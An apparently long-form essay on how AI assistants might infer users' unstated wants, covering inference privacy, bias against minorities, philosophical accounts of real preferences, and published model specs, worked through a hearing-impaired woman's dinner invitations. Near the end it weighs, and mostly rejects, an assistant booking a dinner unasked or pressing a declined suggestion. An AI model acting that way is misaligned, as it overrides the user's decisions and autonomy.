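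People can reveal sensitive facts without mentioning them. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues studied the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay, so the model relied mostly on less obvious clues, such as taste in music and television.

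Language models can make such guesses from ordinary writing. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as income, location and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the model could still infer many of these details after a commercial tool had removed obvious clues from the text.

When a condition is rare, even an accurate system can wrongly flag many people. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 users have serious debts. If the assistant correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other users, it will flag 40 people who have serious debts and 95 who don't. If it then steers all 135 towards cheaper products, most of them will get worse suggestions for no reason, and probably won't know why.

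People may also share more than they realise. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster from day to day when the assistant remembered earlier conversations, but these people did not report sharing more than the others. The effect was small, and the difference in the average number of details (3.34 against 3.04) could be due to chance. Still, the findings suggest that we shouldn't rely on people to notice when they are sharing more with an assistant.

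Companies often respond by excluding sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, say that the company considers both the content and the context of a conversation when deciding whether an ad is appropriate. This should prevent some of the most obvious intrusions. However, a conversation about quiet restaurants could reveal a hearing problem without appearing to be about health. A filter that checks only the subject would miss this, so a company would also have to check what its system had inferred.

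Another safeguard is to show people what a system has inferred about them and let them correct it. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues tested a page where Google listed the interests it used to choose ads. Removing an interest reduced the related ads. But when simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, the ads they saw changed while the listed interests did not. So these controls can work, but only for the inferences a company reveals.

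European law offers some protection. In 2022, the European Union's highest court ruled that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation deserves the same special protection as a direct statement of it. This makes it harder for companies to argue that a guess is not personal data. But the ruling doesn't ensure that people find out when a system has made a guess about them, and they can't easily complain about guesses they don't know about.

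### People unlike the majority

An assistant that knows little about someone has to rely on what similar people want. This usually helps most people, but the average can hide how badly it serves the rest. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people with hearing loss mainly speak, and 80% of them would like captions at dinner. The other 50 mainly use sign language, and only 20% of them would like captions, because most would prefer an interpreter or friends who sign. An assistant that offers everyone captions is right for 770 of the 1,000 people, but for only 10 of the 50 signers.

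The error is worse when the majority have had options that the minority lacked. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting the error would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

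This is the same mistake as assuming that the woman had captions at every dinner she refused, but about needs rather than wants. An assistant could easily repeat it by concluding from purchases that poor people don't want holidays, or from bookings that wheelchair users don't like the theatre.

A safeguard has worked reasonably well here. When the researchers and the algorithm's manufacturer changed it to predict patients' health as well as their costs, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. They could do this because the hospitals had separate records of how ill patients were. Equivalent records of what people would want if they had better options seldom exist, so developers would have to create them by offering those options to some people from each group.

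Developers should also report how accurate an assistant is for each group, since a 77% average would not show how accurate it is for the signers. But they would need to know who belongs to which group, and some people have good reasons not to say. Developers could ask volunteers to take a separate test instead of inferring everyone's group from their conversations.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid guessing about individuals. A restaurant's booking page could tell every customer that it offers captions, quiet tables and space for an interpreter. The woman would learn about captions without anyone singling her out, and a signer could ask for something else. This works best for cheap, widely useful options, because people would ignore a page that listed everything.

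The wording of an offer can influence people even when the offer is made to everyone. In a 2016 trial, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues offered HIV tests to patients in an American emergency department. The share of patients who had a test was 38% when they had to request it, 51% when staff asked whether they wanted it, and 66% when staff said they would do it unless the patient declined. Some of the extra patients may have wanted a test but been too embarrassed to request it, while others may have just gone along with the staff. The restaurant should therefore offer an option such as captions with a neutral question and an unticked box.

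## Who may say what a person really wants?

Suppose the assistant tells the woman with hearing loss about captions and she replies that she prefers quiet evenings, but the assistant still estimates that she would enjoy the dinners. One account of what she wants has to take priority, whether it is her own, that of a better-informed version of her, or one based on a public standard of what people need. Some AI researchers would rather decide how an assistant should behave without settling what she really wants.

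### Her present word

The simplest rule is to go by what she says now. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can. His argument is weak here because she has never been to a dinner with captions and knows little about what one would be like.

A better argument is about power. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that those who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what people say, and even coerce them in the name of their freedom. The victims can't refute the claim, because any protest can be treated as proof that they don't know their own minds. An assistant that controls someone's calendar and bank card has a small version of this power. If it may discount her refusals, she can't stop it by refusing. Philip Pettit, who writes about freedom as the absence of domination, would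 object to this even if the assistant always guessed well, because she would still depend on its goodwill.

But the rule leaves adapted preferences as they are. Jayamma, the brick-kiln labourer in Nussbaum's account, never asked for equal pay, so an assistant that followed the rule would do nothing about her wages. The rule also gives no guidance on subjects the person has never discussed, such as captions before anyone has mentioned them to the woman.

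Defenders can reply that her word should be final about what the assistant does, but that the assistant can still tell her captions exist, and she may then say something different. This helps someone who has never imagined the option. It does much less for someone who hears all the facts and remains resigned. Defenders have to accept that limitation, but they can point out that an assistant allowed to override resignation will sometimes mistake contentment for resignation and override that too.

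### A better-informed self

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a standard that allows people to be wrong about their own good without handing the decision to anyone else. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and situation, and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so by Railton's standard, drinking them is good for Lonnie.

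The standard is what the advisor would want for the actual person, rather than for themselves. A fully informed version of the woman would not need a trial of captions, because she would already know whether she liked them, but she might still want her less informed self to have one.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that any single advisor could compare all the lives open to someone, because she would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out that some lives depend on not knowing the others. Part of what it is like to be a certain kind of Amish person, for instance, is never having known the alternatives. If the advisor sampled the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would still have to compare the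 lives from some outlook, and each life might lead her to a different one.

Rosati argued that people need certain traits to appreciate certain lives, so an advisor who could appreciate all of them might have little in common with the person she was advising. That person would then have no clear reason to care what the advisor wants. Sobel also worried that an advisor used to much richer lives might think the person's actual life barely worth living. This should particularly alarm disabled people, who already meet observers who think this about their lives.

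A more modest advisor avoids many of these objections. To choose between a dinner and an evening at home, the woman needs to know how well captions work, what they cost and how tired she will be afterwards, not what every possible life is like. She may also remember what dinners were like before her hearing failed. The objections are stronger when the option is unlike anything the person has known, as it would be for someone deaf since birth. But a modest advisor also has less authority. It can tell the woman whether she would enjoy next Friday, but not how she should live.

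The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a goal for a very powerful AI system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI system that knew this and served Fred's wishes would give him box B. Yudkowsky extended this to all of humanity. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

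Yudkowsky also named three warning signs. *Spread* is uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads, *muddle* is conflict within the person's wishes, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred's case has almost no distance, since he would change his request as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. If the assistant can't explain to the woman why she would want the dinners, that is a good reason to distrust its conclusion.

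In practice, nobody can consult the better-informed self. The assistant only has its own estimate of what that self would say, which could be wrong. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 women would want the dinners if they were fully informed. The assistant predicts correctly for 80% of the women who would want them and 80% of those who would not, and the women's own answers are right 70% of the time in both groups. If their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, 190 women will say no when the assistant predicts yes. Of these, 120 would want the dinners and 70 would not.

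So the assistant would be right in 63% of these disagreements, less than the 75% it needed, on the earlier figures, before accepting an invitation for her. To reach 75%, its predictions would have to be right 87.5% of the time, and even that figure leaves out any harm to her from being overruled. An assistant can therefore know people's wants better than they do, on average, and still have good reason to accept a no.

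More information won't always identify one correct set of wants either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that aiming for informed preferences can help when people are still learning what they like. But people's values also drift, change by choice, or adapt to oppressive surroundings. In those cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so aiming for informed preferences doesn't settle which to follow.

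### A public standard of flourishing

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) starts from what people need to live a minimally good life. She wrote it largely for development workers, who often meet people who seem content with very little. For Khader, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we would expect it to change in better conditions. She wants people from different cultures to work out the standard of flourishing together, so it has to be minimal and fairly vague.

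A preference that meets this description gives an outsider a reason to investigate with the person, but not the right to overrule them. A woman who always eats last and least may believe that women need less food than men. Or she may know that she is undernourished, but expect her husband to throw her out if she complains. In the first case, information about nutrition might help. In the second, a lecture about nutrition would be insulting, and she probably needs an income or somewhere safe to go. An outsider can't tell which is true without talking to her, and she is likely to know better than they do which remedies would backfire.

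This deals with resignation better than the rule that her present word is final, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a perfect advisor. But whoever writes the standard may write their own prejudices into it. A committee of hearing people could easily decide that a good life requires spoken conversation. Khader can reply that a mistake in the standard leads only to an unnecessary conversation, in which the person can point out the mistake. That reply is fair for a single conversation but less convincing for an assistant used by millions, which could make disabled people explain again and again that they are happy.

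By this standard, the woman's refusals alone are no cause for concern, because nobody needs dinner parties to flourish. The assistant has no reason to investigate if she has tea with a friend every week, but it has a reason to ask how she is if she has spoken to nobody for a month. It should then ask about her loneliness before it brings up captions, since she may have lost touch with people for some other reason.

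### Six targets for an AI system

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things developers could align an AI system with, and several of them correspond to the positions above.

| The system does what | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| The person instructs | It may follow the words too literally, like the god who let King Midas turn everything he touched to gold |
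| The person intends | People can intend things that are misinformed or harmful |
| The person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, want to control others, and adapt to having little |
| The person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences they observe, and an informed person can still want something harmful |
| Is in the person's interest | It may still be wrong, as when someone would gain by stealing |
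| It morally ought to do, as the person or society defines this | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose between them |

Gabriel cites Sen on adaptive preferences to argue that a system that learns from people's preferences could be using "heavily compromised" data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Considering people's stated intentions doesn't solve this, because someone who has given up on something won't form an intention to get it. Using informed preferences helps only partly, because a person can know all the facts and still expect too little.

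Gabriel prefers the last target because moral principles can leave people free to direct the system within limits that protect their interests and other people's. His main conclusion is that developers need a fair way to choose those principles when people disagree, which doesn't require finding the true moral theory. On this view, the question about the woman becomes who should set the rules for an assistant that has to guess what she really wants.

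### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, which are narrower than morality as a whole, so a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. People's preferences still matter, but as evidence of the values and reasons behind them.

For example, the woman may prefer to stay at home because she values good conversation and is miserable sitting through one she can't follow. With working captions, the same value could lead her to prefer the dinner. An assistant that recorded only "prefers quiet evenings" would miss the value behind her preference.

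According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already train models to meet standards of this kind, although they call this learning human preferences. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally like to receive it.

On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person values, or that a preference from one part of life carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It puts people's deeper values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. The main advantage of this approach is that the assistant can behave well even when it is unsure what the person wants, as it usually will be.

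However, a profession's standards can be wrong. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Many of them presumably thought that this was what a good doctor did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reply that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, and that society has yet to decide what makes a good AI assistant. Standards can change. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97% of doctors preferred to tell patients, but the change came too late for those who had not been told in the meantime. Still, people can read and dispute a written standard much more easily than an assistant's private theory of who they really are.

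### What developers tell their models

At present, AI companies write most of these standards themselves. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and list five things for Claude to consider when it helps someone:

- *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally.
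- *Final goals* are the reasons behind the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.
- *Background desiderata* are standards that the person might never think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.
- *Autonomy* is the person's right to make decisions about their own life.
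- *Wellbeing* includes how the person's life goes in the long term as well as their immediate interests.

The advice about bugs also suits many unarticulated wants, because pointing something out informs people and lets them decide what to do. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They also tell it to care about people's wellbeing without being paternalistic. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, a standard that resembles Bruckner's test for adaptive preferences.

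These considerations can conflict. Concern for the woman's wellbeing might favour encouraging her to see more people, while respect for her autonomy favours dropping the subject. Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to weigh them case by case. An article in Lawfare criticises this, counting at least fourteen other competing values in the document that Claude has to weigh. It also objects that the emphasis on privacy and self-determination reflects the outlook of rich Western democracies. In some families, an older woman's children would expect a say in whether she went out. One could reply that an assistant that respects the woman's autonomy can still let her daughter decide if the woman asks it to, whereas one that deferred to the family from the start would leave her no way to object.

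OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what people prefer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), summarises this guidance as telling the model to adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

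In a passage of the revised document that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines their agency. The model should consider how the person might respond to relevant facts or more time to think, and may raise these points with them. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The model can therefore use what the person would want if better informed as a basis for suggestions, but not as authority to act. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also check with users when it sees a new opportunity they might want.

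Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. The woman who has heard about captions and declined would be a useful hard case. Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs.

### Applying the rules to the dinner

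The assistant could take any of four actions before the woman has said anything about captions. It could mention once, in private, that they exist. It could offer to borrow a pair of captioning glasses for her. It could set up a trial by ordering the loan and arranging a small dinner. Or it could accept her friends' next invitation without asking her. The table shows what each position seems to imply about these actions, though its supporters might disagree about the details.

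| Who or what decides | Mention | Offer | Trial | Unasked booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her present word | Yes, unless she has asked not to hear about such things | Yes, on the same condition | Only once she agrees | No |
| Her better-informed self | Yes, if that self would want her to know | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps before she agrees | Perhaps, if the assistant is sure enough |
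| A public standard of flourishing | Yes, as ordinary information | Yes | Only once she agrees | No |
| Standards for an assistant | Yes | Yes, without pressure | Only once she agrees | No |

All four permit the mention in most cases. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules seem to permit it too, since it resembles pointing out a bug or a new opportunity. If she has been hiding her hearing loss, the mention should be general, such as a note about what the restaurant provides.

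Only the better-informed self could justify the unasked booking, and less often than it first appears. The advisor wants what is good for the woman as she is, and she may hate having other people run her life. If so, the advisor would tell the assistant to ask first, even if she were certain to enjoy the dinner. The two companies' rules also count against the booking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model should fill in details a user has left out while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Deciding that she will go to a dinner goes beyond filling in a detail, such as which table to book for a dinner she has asked for.

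The positions differ more once she has said no. If what she says now is final, the assistant should drop the subject until she raises it. An assistant that trusted its estimate of what she would want if better informed might keep trying with better arguments, which could turn into the kind of influence that changes what she wants. Khader's approach would justify returning to the subject only if she seemed dangerously isolated. A good human assistant would probably let it go, but might mention it once more if something important changed, such as the release of a new model that works in noisy rooms. That seems the best of these answers, provided she can tell the assistant never to mention it again.

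She can also approve bookings in advance. After a few successful dinners, she might tell the assistant to accept any invitation from her sister if the restaurant is quiet enough for captions. All four positions would then normally allow it to accept without asking her each time. The instruction covers only her sister's invitations, however confident the assistant is that she would enjoy others.
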